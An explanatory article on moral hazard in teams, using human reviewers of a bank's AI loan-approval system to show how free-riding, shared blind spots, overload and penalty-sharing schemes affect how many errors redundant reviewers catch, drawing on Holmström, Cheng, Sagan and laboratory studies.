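# Moral hazard in teams and free-riding among multiple reviewers

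## Why a second reviewer can change how hard the first one looks

Moral hazard in teams arises when several people produce a result together, effort is a burden to each of them, and nobody can see who put in the effort. Each then has a reason to leave the work to the others, which economists call free-riding. The problem matters wherever an organisation assigns several people to the same check, such as two nurses verifying a dose or a group of employees reviewing an AI system's decisions. Organisations add reviewers to make it more likely that somebody catches a mistake, but an extra reviewer can make it less likely, though only under fairly specific conditions.

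People usually justify a second reviewer by multiplying miss rates. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, the argument goes, both miss the same error only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Engineers make the same calculation for machines. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of backup systems in aviation, gives the example of a part with a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. The chance that two such parts side by side both fail is 0.00000001, a ten-thousandfold improvement calculated without a laboratory test.

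The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is independence, meaning that a miss by one reviewer doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. The second, usually unstated, is that the first reviewer still misses 20% after the second arrives. This is mostly a safe assumption for machines, since an aircraft engine runs no worse because there is another on the opposite wing. But people know when they have a backup. Downer uses the political scientist Scott Sagan's term "social shirking" for what can follow, where each person believes that the other will do whatever they leave undone.

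### A bank, an AI system and n reviewers

A bank might use an AI system to approve or refuse loan applications and have human reviewers check its decisions. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) rates AI loan approval as high-risk, which gives banks good reason to want this check. It describes a loan officer who reads each recommendation, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and then approves or overrides it. Researchers also commonly use lending decisions in laboratory experiments. In the experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants received eleven facts about an applicant and judged whether the person was creditworthy. The researchers chose this task partly because most laypeople understand the question.

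In the bank's case, the AI's decision on an application is wrong with a small known probability p, say 2%. There are n reviewers, and each privately chooses how much effort to spend. Effort lowers a reviewer's miss probability m, the chance of overlooking an error that is present. The bank corrects the decision if at least one reviewer catches the error. If they all miss it, the decision stands and each reviewer loses a bonus of B, say $5,000.

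If n identical, independent reviewers each miss an error with probability m, they all miss it with probability m^n. Total scrutiny is the probability that at least one reviewer catches an error that is present, which is 1 − m^n. A lone reviewer who misses 20% of errors provides total scrutiny of 80%.

This is the structure of Cheng's *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005), a short formal model of people guarding a system against errors. Reviewer i wants to minimise

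p × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ × B + c(mᵢ),

where c(mᵢ) is the cost of the effort that brings reviewer i's miss probability down to mᵢ. Doing nothing costs nothing and misses everything, while a perfect check would be infinitely costly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) has a one-reviewer version, in which the final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the human then fails to notice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer who reads carefully for t minutes has a miss probability of 1/√(1 + 2t), and that each minute costs the reviewer 80 cents' worth of effort. The miss probability is then about 30% after five minutes and 20% after twelve. If nobody checks an application, the reviewer's expected loss on it is 2% of $5,000, or $100.

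Working alone, the reviewer does best by checking for twelve minutes. Cutting the check to five would save $5.60 of effort but raise the expected penalty from $20 to $30. Suppose the bank adds a colleague who also reads for twelve minutes and catches four-fifths of whatever the first reviewer lets through. The same cut now raises the expected penalty only from $4 to $6. It still saves $5.60, so the first reviewer cuts, and the colleague has the same incentive to do so.

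The reviewers stop cutting their time at about five minutes each. With the colleague missing 30%, a reviewer who went back to twelve minutes would spend $5.60 more to save about $3. A reviewer who cut further, to about two and a half minutes, would miss 40%, which would save less than $2 and cost about $3. Neither reviewer gains by changing only their own effort, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is symmetric because the reviewers are identical and make the same choice.

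### What the concepts mean at the loan desk

Moral hazard arises when a person's effort is burdensome to them, matters to others and cannot be observed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) describes the standard case, in which an employer cannot directly see what an agent does, and the agent may raise their own payoff in ways that lower the joint surplus. At the bank, a reviewer can click "confirmed" after thirty seconds, and the file looks the same as it would after twelve minutes.

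Results don't reliably show how hard someone worked either, because they also depend on luck. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the economist Bengt Holmström writes the result as effort plus a random term that the agent does not control. Results can also depend on colleagues' work. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (2026) models an analyst whose report passes through later reviewers who never learn how hard the analyst worked. If they fix a careless report, the analyst still receives any bonus for a correct final answer.

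Malenfant (2026) notes in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* that an extra unit of effort may add more to the team's output than it costs, while the worker's own share of that gain is less than the cost. For example, an extra minute on a loan file might save the bank $3 and the reviewer 50 cents, but cost the reviewer 80 cents.

Malenfant tested the inequality on AI agents, which could keep a small reward or pay to uncover a hazard in another agent's case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the predicted threshold and always paid when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying went against its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. The result is weak evidence about loan officers, because these were software agents that had the payoffs spelled out for them. It does show that an agent may or may not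 follow the incentive the inequality describes.

Free-riding means putting in less effort because others' effort will produce the shared benefit anyway. The reviewer who drops from twelve minutes to five because a colleague is reading the same file is free-riding. This can leave everyone worse off. If both reviewers read for seven minutes, each would bear about $12.30 in effort and expected penalty, compared with about $13.10 if both read for five. They don't both read for seven because a reviewer whose colleague does so can reduce that to about $11.80 by going back to five.

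Still, whether slacking is a reviewer's best choice depends on what the other reviewer does. A reviewer who learns that the colleague is on holiday should go back to spending twelve minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the general point that contributing may serve a person's own interest when contributors are few and the good is important.

Two reviewers' efforts are strategic substitutes if more effort by one lowers the other's reason to work, and strategic complements if it raises it. At this bank they are substitutes, because one catch is enough to reverse the AI, so a careful colleague makes the other's care less valuable. If the bank instead reversed the AI only when both reviewers objected, a reviewer's catch would have no effect unless the colleague also looked, and their efforts would be complements. David Hume's example of two neighbours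 draining a shared meadow, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is of this second type, because each neighbour can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought that two people would manage this and a thousand would not, but when efforts are substitutes, free-riding can be a problem even with two.

The cost-to-stake ratio, r, is the cost of checking divided by the expected loss the reviewer bears if nobody checks. It is most useful when the reviewer is only choosing whether to check. If a twelve-minute check costs $9.60 and the expected loss is $100, r is about 0.1. If the AI improves until only 0.2% of its decisions are wrong, the expected loss falls to $10 and r rises to 0.96. A check that catches 80% of errors then saves $8 but costs $9.60, so even a lone reviewer would skip it.

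### Less effort each does not mean fewer errors caught

People who worry about extra reviewers tend to treat three claims as one: that each reviewer works less, that their total effort falls, and that the group catches fewer errors. The loan example shows how these claims differ.

Each of two reviewers works less than a lone reviewer would, reading for five minutes instead of twelve. In Cheng's model, individual effort always falls as the team grows. Here total effort also falls, from twelve minutes to ten, yet the pair catches more errors. Each reviewer misses 30% of errors, but together they miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the share caught rises from 80% with one reviewer to 91% with two.

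Two reviewers who spend five minutes each on a file can catch more errors than one who spends twelve, because a reviewer finds most of the errors in the first few minutes. Reading on from minute six to minute twelve adds little, while a second person's first five minutes add a lot, provided that the two do not overlook the same errors. The fall in total effort is fragile because it depends on the cost of effort and on how effort is measured. Total effort fell from twelve minutes to ten, but if effort meant the share of errors that each reviewer catches, the sum would have risen from 0.8 to 1.4.

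For the pair to do worse than one reviewer, each would have to miss more than about 45% of errors, because 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 20%. In the example, each would have to read for less than two minutes, down from twelve. That is a large drop, but it is possible, because Cheng shows that undetected errors can rise or fall as the team grows, depending on how the burden of effort changes with the miss probability.

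Much of the confusion comes from comparing two reviewers' results sometimes with the expected miss rate and sometimes with one reviewer's. A bank that multiplied its two reviewers' miss rates expected to miss 4% and actually misses 9%. If it relaxed other safeguards because it expected 4%, it may have a real problem. It is still better off than with one reviewer, who would miss 20%. The same question arose about guards at nuclear plants, where Sagan argued that more guards might produce less security. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit.

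Evidence of diffused responsibility calls for the same care. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) tried out a template for documenting human oversight on an AI hiring system and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse across the two designated overseers. That risk is a reason to expect less effort from each overseer, but it doesn't show how many errors the two would catch between them.

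### Other reasons why reviewers fail together

Free-riding weakens a reviewer's motive to check carefully, but two reviewers who both work as hard as ever can still miss the same errors if they share a blind spot.

Suppose both reviewers read for the full twelve minutes and each still misses 20 errors in every 100. Neither could have spotted seven of these, perhaps because the forged payslips follow a pattern that the bank's training never covered. Each reviewer misses another 13 of the 93 visible errors by chance. Together they miss all seven plus about two of the visible ones, or roughly 9%, which is the same figure that free-riding produced. A larger penalty would not help them catch the seven.

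Redundant machines can fail together even though no shirking is involved. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer encountered a number too large for it to handle and passed control to an identical backup. Downer recounts that the backup shut down for the same reason milliseconds later. Similarly, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models used as judges together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

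Human reviewers of an AI system share an obvious influence, the AI's own recommendation. In a test on court judgments against defendants, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people tended to over-rely on incorrect AI advice, though the differences were small. Two loan reviewers who see the same confident "approve" may both lean toward approving.

Reviewers may also influence each other. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues of double-checking in hospitals. Staff complied with the rule more than 90% of the time, but the two checks were truly independent in only 1% of cases. Without that independence, multiplying the two checkers' miss rates hardly gives the chance that both miss an error, however conscientious the staff.

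Overload can also make reviewers miss more errors, even if neither relies on the other, because they have less time for each file. Suppose the bank sends every file to two reviewers without hiring anyone. Each reviewer now has twice as many files and six minutes for each, and misses about 28% of errors. Together, the two let through about 8%. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poor at sustaining attention through long passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI outputs quickly.

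Free-riding, blind spots and overload can all produce much the same number of undetected errors, so the bank cannot tell them apart from that number. It would have to look at each reviewer separately. A free-rider misses more errors when a colleague is reading the same file than when working alone with the same number of files. A reviewer with a blind spot misses the same errors either way, and an overloaded reviewer misses fewer when given fewer files.

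Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, a study of human checking in high-hazard industries, drew on a safety review for a British nuclear operator. The problems they list include staff believing someone else would spot any errors, checks becoming habitual, and perceived time pressure. They also warn against designing a check so that the first person passes information to the second, who then expects a particular answer and misses the error.

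## Holmström's team: why a shared penalty cannot make everyone work

In the loan example so far, each reviewer loses a full $5,000 bonus when a wrong decision gets past everyone. Many organisations would instead divide the loss. If two reviewers miss a problem with a loan and it costs the bank $5,000, charging them $2,500 each seems fair and recovers the full loss, but it halves each reviewer's financial incentive to prevent the mistake.

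In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) proved that if nobody can observe individual effort, and the members of a team divide exactly what the team produces, no way of dividing it will lead all of them to put in the efficient effort. Efficient effort is the amount that maximizes the team's output minus everyone's cost of effort.

### Why the shares cannot add up

The model has n people. Person i privately chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs them vᵢ(aᵢ). Their efforts together produce a single output worth x dollars, which everyone can see. Luck plays no part, so the same efforts always produce the same output. A sharing rule pays person i an amount sᵢ(x) that depends only on the output, and the payments must satisfy budget balance:

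s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x, whatever x turns out to be.

Payments can be negative, so the rule may include fines, but the money from a fine has to go to another member of the team.

At the efficient point, one more unit of effort by any member adds exactly as much output as it costs that member:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Members who look after their own interests count only the part of the extra output that they receive. They stop where

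sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Both equations can hold for every member only if sᵢ′(x) = 1 for all i, which means that each person receives the whole of any extra dollar the team produces. But the team has only that one dollar to hand out, so the members' shares of it sum to one, not n.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's paper, calls this short argument a "Fake Proof" because it assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. A team could instead choose a rule with a sudden jump, such as a heavy fine if output falls below some level.

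The full proof also covers sharing rules with jumps. Suppose all five members of a team are working efficiently and output then falls by $1. Any of them could have caused the fall by easing off slightly, which at the efficient point would have saved that person about $1 of effort. Since nobody can tell who it was, the rule has to cut each member's pay by about $1, or about $5 in total, to deter them all. But the team has lost only $1, so a balanced rule can cut total pay by only $1. A heavier fine on one member doesn't help, because the money goes to the others, who then have less to fear from slacking.

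The theorem depends on the assumptions that the members don't mind risk and that the efficient outcome requires some work from all of them.

### Splitting a $5,000 loss

For the loan reviewers, let x now stand for one reviewer's effort. Each unit of effort costs k, and a reviewer who puts in x units misses an error with probability e^(−x). One unit reduces the miss probability to 37%, and two units reduce it to 14%. Efforts add up because e^(−x₁) × e^(−x₂) = e^(−(x₁ + x₂)), so two people who do one unit each are as likely to catch an error as one person who does two. A second reviewer therefore has no technical advantage, and any change in the number of errors caught comes from incentives alone.

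The AI errs with probability p, an undetected error costs the bank L, and the n reviewers split that loss equally. If X is their total effort, reviewer i wants to minimise

(pL/n) × e^(−X) + k × xᵢ.

The reviewers stop adding effort when another unit would save each of them no more in expected penalty than it costs, which is where (pL/n) × e^(−X) = k. Rearranging gives the undetected-error probability:

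e^(−X) = n × k/(pL) = n × r.

Here r is the cost-to-stake ratio of a reviewer who bears the whole loss. If 2% of decisions are wrong and each error causes a $5,000 loss, the stake is $100 per decision. If a unit of effort costs $10, then r is 10/100, or 0.1.

| Reviewers splitting the loss | Errors that get through | Total cost of effort per application | Expected loss per application | Sum of the two |
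|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $23 | $10 | $33 |
| 2 | 20% | $16 | $20 | $36 |
| 3 | 30% | $12 | $30 | $42 |
| 10 | 100% | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The efficient share of errors that get through is 10% however many reviewers there are, because the bank's loss and the cost of a unit of effort stay the same. A lone reviewer achieves this. With two reviewers the share rises to 20%, and with three to 30%, although each reviewer is as capable as before. With ten, each stands to lose $10 on an unchecked application, and even the first unit of effort costs $10, so nobody checks.

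If each reviewer bears the whole of L, the n disappears from the equation and the figure stays at 10%. Two reviewers then do half the work each, and this free-riding is harmless if the bank's $5,000 loss is counted once. But the reviewers stand to lose $10,000 between them, so they would both gain by agreeing to check even harder. That is why the pair in the earlier example would have preferred seven minutes each to five.

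The jump from 10% to 20% also depends on the shape of the cost-of-effort curve. In the earlier example, where each reader's first few minutes were the most productive, splitting the $5,000 between the two reviewers would raise the share of errors that get through from 9% to about 13%, still well below a lone reviewer's 20%.

When reviewers' efforts simply add up, the bank can also get back to 10% by charging one reviewer the full $5,000 and the others nothing, which balances the budget. This doesn't contradict Holmström, because in that case one person can do all the work as well as several can. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) examines when making a single person responsible solves a free-rider problem. Charging only one reviewer is a poor solution if the bank wants two readers because each notices things the other overlooks. The reviewer who pays nothing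 has no reason to read.

### Letting an outsider keep the money

When each of two reviewers pays $5,000 for a $5,000 mistake, someone outside the team has to receive the extra $5,000. Economists call this outsider a budget breaker. Because the budget breaker can collect penalties from the team or pay it bonuses, the members' total pay need not equal the team's output. Holmström saw this as a new reason for firms to have owners who are not also the workers. Such an owner can run a scheme in which pay and output differ, but a partnership that divides everything among its members cannot.

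A fixed fee can keep the reviewers from ending up worse off. Each of the two expects to pay $10 in penalties per application and puts in about $11.50 of effort, so paying each a fee of $21.50 per application would cover the penalties and the effort. The fee doesn't depend on the outcome, so it doesn't weaken the incentive to check.

The best-known form of budget breaking is a group target. Suppose that four reviewers save the bank $100 on a batch of applications if they all work, and that each one who slacks lowers the savings by $20. For each reviewer, the effort of working is equivalent to losing $15. If they split the savings equally and all work, each gets $25, or $10 after subtracting the effort. A reviewer who slacks while the others work gets a quarter of $80, which is $20, with no effort to subtract. So they all slack, and the savings fall to $20.

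Suppose the bank instead pays each reviewer $25 if the savings reach $100 and nothing if they fall short. A reviewer who slacks while the others work loses the whole $25 and ends up $10 worse off. So all four will work, as long as each expects the others to. Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* that the target succeeds because each member's effort determines whether the team reaches it.

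The scheme has a second equilibrium, though, because a reviewer who expects a colleague to slack knows the team will miss the target anyway and has no reason to work. The threat also has to be believable. If the savings come in at $80, all four reviewers would rather cancel the agreement and share the $80 than forfeit it. They need an outsider who has a right to the money and will insist on taking it.

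### When a diligent team is unlucky

According to Rasmusen, free-riding returns under a group target if output is subject to random noise or if members are unsure exactly where the target lies. In either case, easing off a little makes failure only slightly more likely, rather than certain.

Luck matters a great deal in loan reviewing. Out of 1,000 applications, the AI gets about 20 wrong, and a team that catches the efficient 90% of these errors misses about two. If the team gets its bonus only when it misses none, it will still lose the bonus about 86% of the time. If it slackens and its miss rate doubles to 20%, that chance rises only to about 98%.

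A bank could compensate with a larger penalty, but it would then punish diligent teams more heavily too. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, treat the target as a statistical test. The employer wants a target that a hard-working team will usually meet and a team with one shirker will usually miss. They prove that such a target is harder to find as the team grows.

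Suppose that one shirker lowers output by $20 and that luck moves each person's contribution up or down, independently, with a standard deviation of $10. For each team size, the employer sets the target so that a team with one shirker misses it 80% of the time. A diligent person working alone would then miss it 12% of the time, a diligent team of four 44% of the time, and a diligent team of sixteen 63% of the time. Random variation in total output grows with the team while the loss from one shirker stays at $20, so the shirker becomes harder to detect. If the scheme does make everyone work, every penalty falls on people who did nothing wrong.

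Rasmusen and Zenger looked for signs of this in a 1979 survey of American workers. Salaried and other non-hourly staff in firms with fewer than 25 employees reported working 2.4 hours a week more than those in firms with at least 1,000. This is weak support for the idea that small teams can use stronger incentives. Hours are a rough measure of effort, and hourly workers also worked almost an hour more in the smallest firms, though the model predicts no difference for them.

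Charging each reviewer the full loss avoids some of this trouble because the penalty doesn't depend on a target. The expected penalty rises smoothly with the expected number of undetected errors. But the reviewers have to be able to bear the risk. With two undetected errors per 1,000 applications on average, each reviewer would owe $10,000 on average, and would owe $20,000 or more about one time in seven. If a reviewer doesn't have $20,000, the bank cannot collect the full penalty, which weakens the incentive. Reviewers who can pay will want a higher salary in return for the risk.

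The bank could pay bonuses for good results instead of collecting fines for bad ones. Rasmusen and Zenger point out that the employer then has a reason to misreport the results, and may not be able to afford a large bonus for the whole team at once.

### Punishing all but one

Risk aversion usually makes incentive problems worse, because people who dislike risk have to be paid to accept it. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed how a team can use risk aversion to deter free-riding without an outsider to take the money. If output falls short, the members hold a lottery. Under the "scapegoat" contract, one randomly chosen member pays a penalty and the others share it. Under the "massacre" contract, everyone pays except one randomly chosen member, who collects everything.

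Suppose each of the four reviewers can afford to lose $100, and one of them slacks, so the savings fall to $80. Under the massacre contract, three reviewers lose $100 each and the fourth, chosen at random, receives $380. The slacker therefore has a three-in-four chance of losing $100 and a one-in-four chance of gaining $380. This is worth $20 on average, the same as an equal split of the $80. A reviewer who didn't mind risk would slack, because working leaves only $10, but one who minded risk enough would work for the safe $10.

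The payments always sum to the output, so the budget balances, but the lottery still makes the members worse off as a group because they dislike risk. The scapegoat contract gives a shirker a one-in-four chance of losing $100 and a three-in-four chance of gaining $60. That also averages $20 but is less risky. Rasmusen proves that if any balanced contract can make everyone work efficiently, the massacre contract can, since it exposes a shirker to the most risk.

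The lottery works only if the members are risk-averse enough or have enough to lose, and reviewers with few savings may have too little to lose. The members would also all prefer to cancel the lottery once they had seen a low output. To prevent this, Rasmusen suggests drawing lots after the members have chosen their effort but before anyone knows the output, when those who have worked have nothing to fear. Even so, few banks would want to fine three of their four reviewers by lot. The greatest weakness, which Rasmusen acknowledges, is that the model leaves out luck. If hard-working teams sometimes miss the target, the massacre contract punishes almost all of their members even though they worked hard.

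### An outsider who gains when the team fails

A budget breaker can also profit when the team fails. In the example with the group target, the outsider gets nothing if the four reviewers save $100, since they receive all of it, but keeps $80 if one of them slacks. The outsider could secretly offer one reviewer $30 to slack. That reviewer would have $30 instead of $10, the outsider would keep $50, and the other three would lose their pay after doing the work.

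Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this temptation could undo the arrangement. They offer this as an explanation for why firms rely much more on active supervision than on budget breaking, even though budget breaking would save the cost of supervisors.

The bank would also be tempted to let errors through. If two reviewers each pay $5,000 for every $5,000 mistake, the bank makes a $5,000 profit on each one they miss. With three reviewers, the profit is $10,000. The bank would then have little financial reason to improve its AI or give the reviewers enough time. It might never act on this incentive, but the reviewers would have to trust it not to. Sending the surplus to charity would remove the profit, but then the bank and its reviewers could both gain by quietly agreeing to drop the fines.

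Large penalties can also distort the work of reviewers who take them seriously. A reviewer who loses $5,000 for a bad loan, and nothing for turning away a good customer, can avoid the penalty by objecting to every loan. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström warned that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional and are typically best avoided. His example was the bank Wells Fargo, where strong but misaligned incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts.

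### Group pay in the laboratory

In *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) tested several of these schemes on 408 students at New York University. Most worked in anonymous groups of six. In each of 25 rounds, every member privately chose a number e between 0 and 100 to represent effort, and paid e²/100 in the experiment's currency for it. A computer added up the six numbers, added a random number between −40 and +40, and multiplied the total by 1.5 to get the group's revenue. Members saw the group's result but never one another's choices.

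Each unit of effort earned the group 1.5, so the efficient choice was 75, where one more unit would also cost 1.5. When the group split its revenue equally, a member received only a sixth of the 1.5 and did best by choosing 12.5, whatever the others did. Students who began with this scheme chose 34.86 on average in the first round and 18.63 in the last. Their average effort fell steadily towards the 12.5 that the theory predicts for selfish members, but never quite reached it.

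A group target did not reliably fix this. In one version, members shared the revenue if output reached 450, or 75 from each of the six, and otherwise received almost nothing. Everyone choosing 75 was an equilibrium, but output typically fell sharply once a group had missed the target often enough.

A group whose members all chose 75 would still miss the target about half the time, because the random number was negative about half the time. Each member could expect to earn only 3.5 per round by cooperating fully, compared with about 17 if everyone coasted under equal sharing. But luck wasn't the whole problem, because target schemes still did worse than competition between teams when Nalbantian and Schotter lowered the target or removed the random number. Members also had to worry that a colleague would fall short and their own effort would be wasted.

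Competition between two groups produced higher average output than any of the target schemes, though average effort still stayed below 60. Each group shared its own revenue, but the group with the lower output also had to pay 360 to the other. The payments balance across the two groups together but not within either one, so each group in effect acts as the other's budget breaker.

In Holmström's 1982 paper, competition helps only by revealing information, for instance when two teams face the same bad luck and comparing them cancels it out. That cannot explain the result here, because the computer drew a separate random number for each group. A likelier reason is that the competing groups had much less to lose by cooperating. If everyone chose 75, a member could expect to earn about 56 per round instead of 3.5.

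*A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* improves on the single prize by making the transfer proportional to the gap between the teams' contributions. Each extra unit of effort changes the payment by a fixed amount, so contributing efficiently is best for each member, whatever they expect others to do. In an experiment, contributions came close to the efficient level when the transfer was set appropriately. A bank could try something similar with two pairs of reviewers who handle comparable applications, though the pairs would have less reason to help each other.

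Nalbantian and Schotter also tested checks on individual workers. A worker earned 112.5, but only 18.75 if the experimenters checked and found an effort below 75. An effort of 75 cost the worker 56.25 and being caught cost 93.75, so slacking was more profitable unless the chance of a check was at least 60%. The median effort was 75 when the chance was 70%, and fell almost to zero when the chance then dropped to 30%. The difference was large, though only 30 students took part in this comparison. The theory also implies that a bank can check less often if it raises the penalty. Doubling the loss from being caught would halve the required chance to 30%.

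A group's history also affected the results. Groups that had first spent 25 rounds sharing revenue equally put in less effort under whichever scheme came next. Groups that had started under a better scheme still slacked once they moved to equal sharing. A bank that fixes its bonus scheme after its reviewers have got used to slacking may therefore get less out of the change than a bank that starts with the better scheme.

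### Measuring more than the team's result

Holmström's theorem does not cover individual checks because they add information about who did what. The theorem applies when people can measure only one team output. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that efficient effort and a balanced budget can generally coexist if there are enough separate measures of output. When each person makes a single choice of effort, three measures are enough for a team of two, and two for any larger team. If one person's slacking shows up mainly in one measure and a colleague's mainly in another, the team can move money away from the likelier culprit.

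Holmström's informativeness principle, which he and Steven Shavell each published in 1979, is that an extra signal is worth using in someone's pay if and only if it carries additional information about what that person did. At the loan desk, a record of which errors each reviewer caught would qualify, even though luck makes it imprecise. The size of a bad loan may not qualify, because a careless reading may make a miss more likely without affecting how much the bank then loses. In that case, the penalty should depend only on the miss, which favours a fixed penalty over a share of the actual loss.

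### A factory where team pay raised output

The students in the laboratory couldn't talk, help one another or see who was slacking. Members of real teams often can, and this may change the outcome. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that moved over three years from paying workers for their own output to paying them for their group's. Productivity rose by 14% on average, although Holmström's reasoning suggests that the change should have weakened each worker's incentive.

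The most likely explanation is that the teams changed how people worked as well as how they were paid. Hamilton and colleagues found the largest gains in the earliest teams and smaller gains as more workers joined, which fits the idea that teams drew on collaborative skills that matter less when people work alone. Teams with a wider mix of abilities also produced more than other teams with the same average ability. Less able members may have learned from their more able teammates, or the more able may have bargained for more work from the rest.

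Highly productive workers tended to join first, although many of them earned less as a result, so money was clearly not the only motive. Some people may also work harder to avoid letting down their colleagues. In a laboratory experiment with real tasks, *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* found that equal sharing raised the output of less able workers, possibly because they wanted to avoid guilt. Colleagues who expect to work together for years can also reward effort and punish slacking. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) lists this kind of repeated play and the budget breaker as the two simple solutions in economic theory.

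The 14% combines the effect of group pay with other effects, since the abler workers tended to join first and the way of working changed at the same time. It still shows that the gains from working together can outweigh the loss of individual incentives. Loan reviewers could make some of the same gains by teaching one another what a forged payslip looks like. But if they discuss an application before each has reached a view, they lose some of the independence that makes a second reader useful.

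## A model of redundant monitors: when more reviewers let more errors through

Even if the bank charges each reviewer the full $5,000 instead of splitting the penalty, adding a second reviewer may still let more errors through. Whether it does depends on how the burden of checking grows as a reviewer checks harder. Cheng worked out the exact condition in 2005, contributing to an older dispute about whether organisations should build in redundancy as engineers do.

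### Landau's case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau begins *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with a flight he took on an airliner that made an emergency landing because of rudder trouble. The pilot explained afterwards that other features of the aircraft had made up for the problem. Landau argues that public agencies can become more reliable in the same way, contrary to a doctrine in public administration that duplication and overlap are wasteful.

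The case for redundancy, like the case for a second reviewer, rests on multiplying failure rates. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization*, quotes Landau's figures, in which three independent systems that each fail 1 time in 100 fail together only 1 time in a million. Each extra system cuts the failure rate a hundredfold but may cost only about as much as the one before. An organisation can therefore be more reliable than any of its parts, and adding another ordinary unit may be cheaper than perfecting the one it has.

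Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each of which works 99% of the time. Without backups, the whole process works only about 37% of the time. Backing up every step with an equally reliable, independent duplicate would raise that to 99%.

Landau also claimed that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect error, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). A bank that has one person read each loan file has nothing to compare the verdict with. If a second person reads the file and disagrees, the bank learns before the borrower defaults that at least one of them is wrong.

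Landau did not claim that redundancy always works. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) point out in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that failures are rarely independent, even though the arithmetic of redundancy requires them to be. They add that a redundant component still generally makes the system less likely to fail.

### Sagan's guards

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, American officials moved quickly to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards could increase the danger they were meant to reduce.

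One reason is that an extra part can destroy the parts it is meant to back up. Sagan, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, supposes that 40% of jet engine failures are violent enough to disable every other engine. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, an aircraft with one engine loses all power on about 1 flight in 1,000. The rate falls to about 0.8 in 1,000 with two engines but rises to 1.2 with three. Boeing made a similar calculation when it chose two engines for the 777. Adding guards carries the same kind of risk, because a recruit may secretly work for the attackers.

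Sagan also argues that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, four senior managers at the company that made its booster rockets at first supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal. The cold had stiffened both seals. A bank makes the same mistake if it lets its AI approve riskier loans because two people now check them.

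The remaining reason is social shirking, and it applies most directly to loan reviewers. Bunn describes the numbers that Sagan used to illustrate it. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every member of the force. Bunn shows how much depends on that assumption by having each new guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead. If a force succeeds when at least one guard does, the two versions give:

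| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Even with Sagan's numbers, a second guard helps, and the force doesn't become worse than a single guard until a fifth guard is added. With Bunn's numbers, six guards are far better than one. Bunn notes that there was no public data on how strong the effect was.

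Other replies were also sceptical. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security force that keeps hiring until people feel safe. In the simulation, infiltrators made the policy backfire, while shirking mainly wasted the extra guards and made the infiltration problem worse.

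Guards may be a poor example of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan reports an objection by the engineer George Apostolakis that one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job alone. Bunn points out that a larger force might also make each guard more willing to fight, since some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they expected to be outgunned. Loan reviewers fit the idea of redundancy better, since one reviewer can catch an error without help.

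### How Cheng derives the loss of effort

Sagan and Bunn both had to assume how quickly people reduce their effort, but a game-theoretic model can derive this from what each person stands to gain. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, had already done so for government agencies, and found that several agencies could be less effective than one because each leaves the work to the others. Ting's agencies also have their own views about policy, which complicates the comparison with reviewers. Cheng's model omits those views and keeps only the free-riding.

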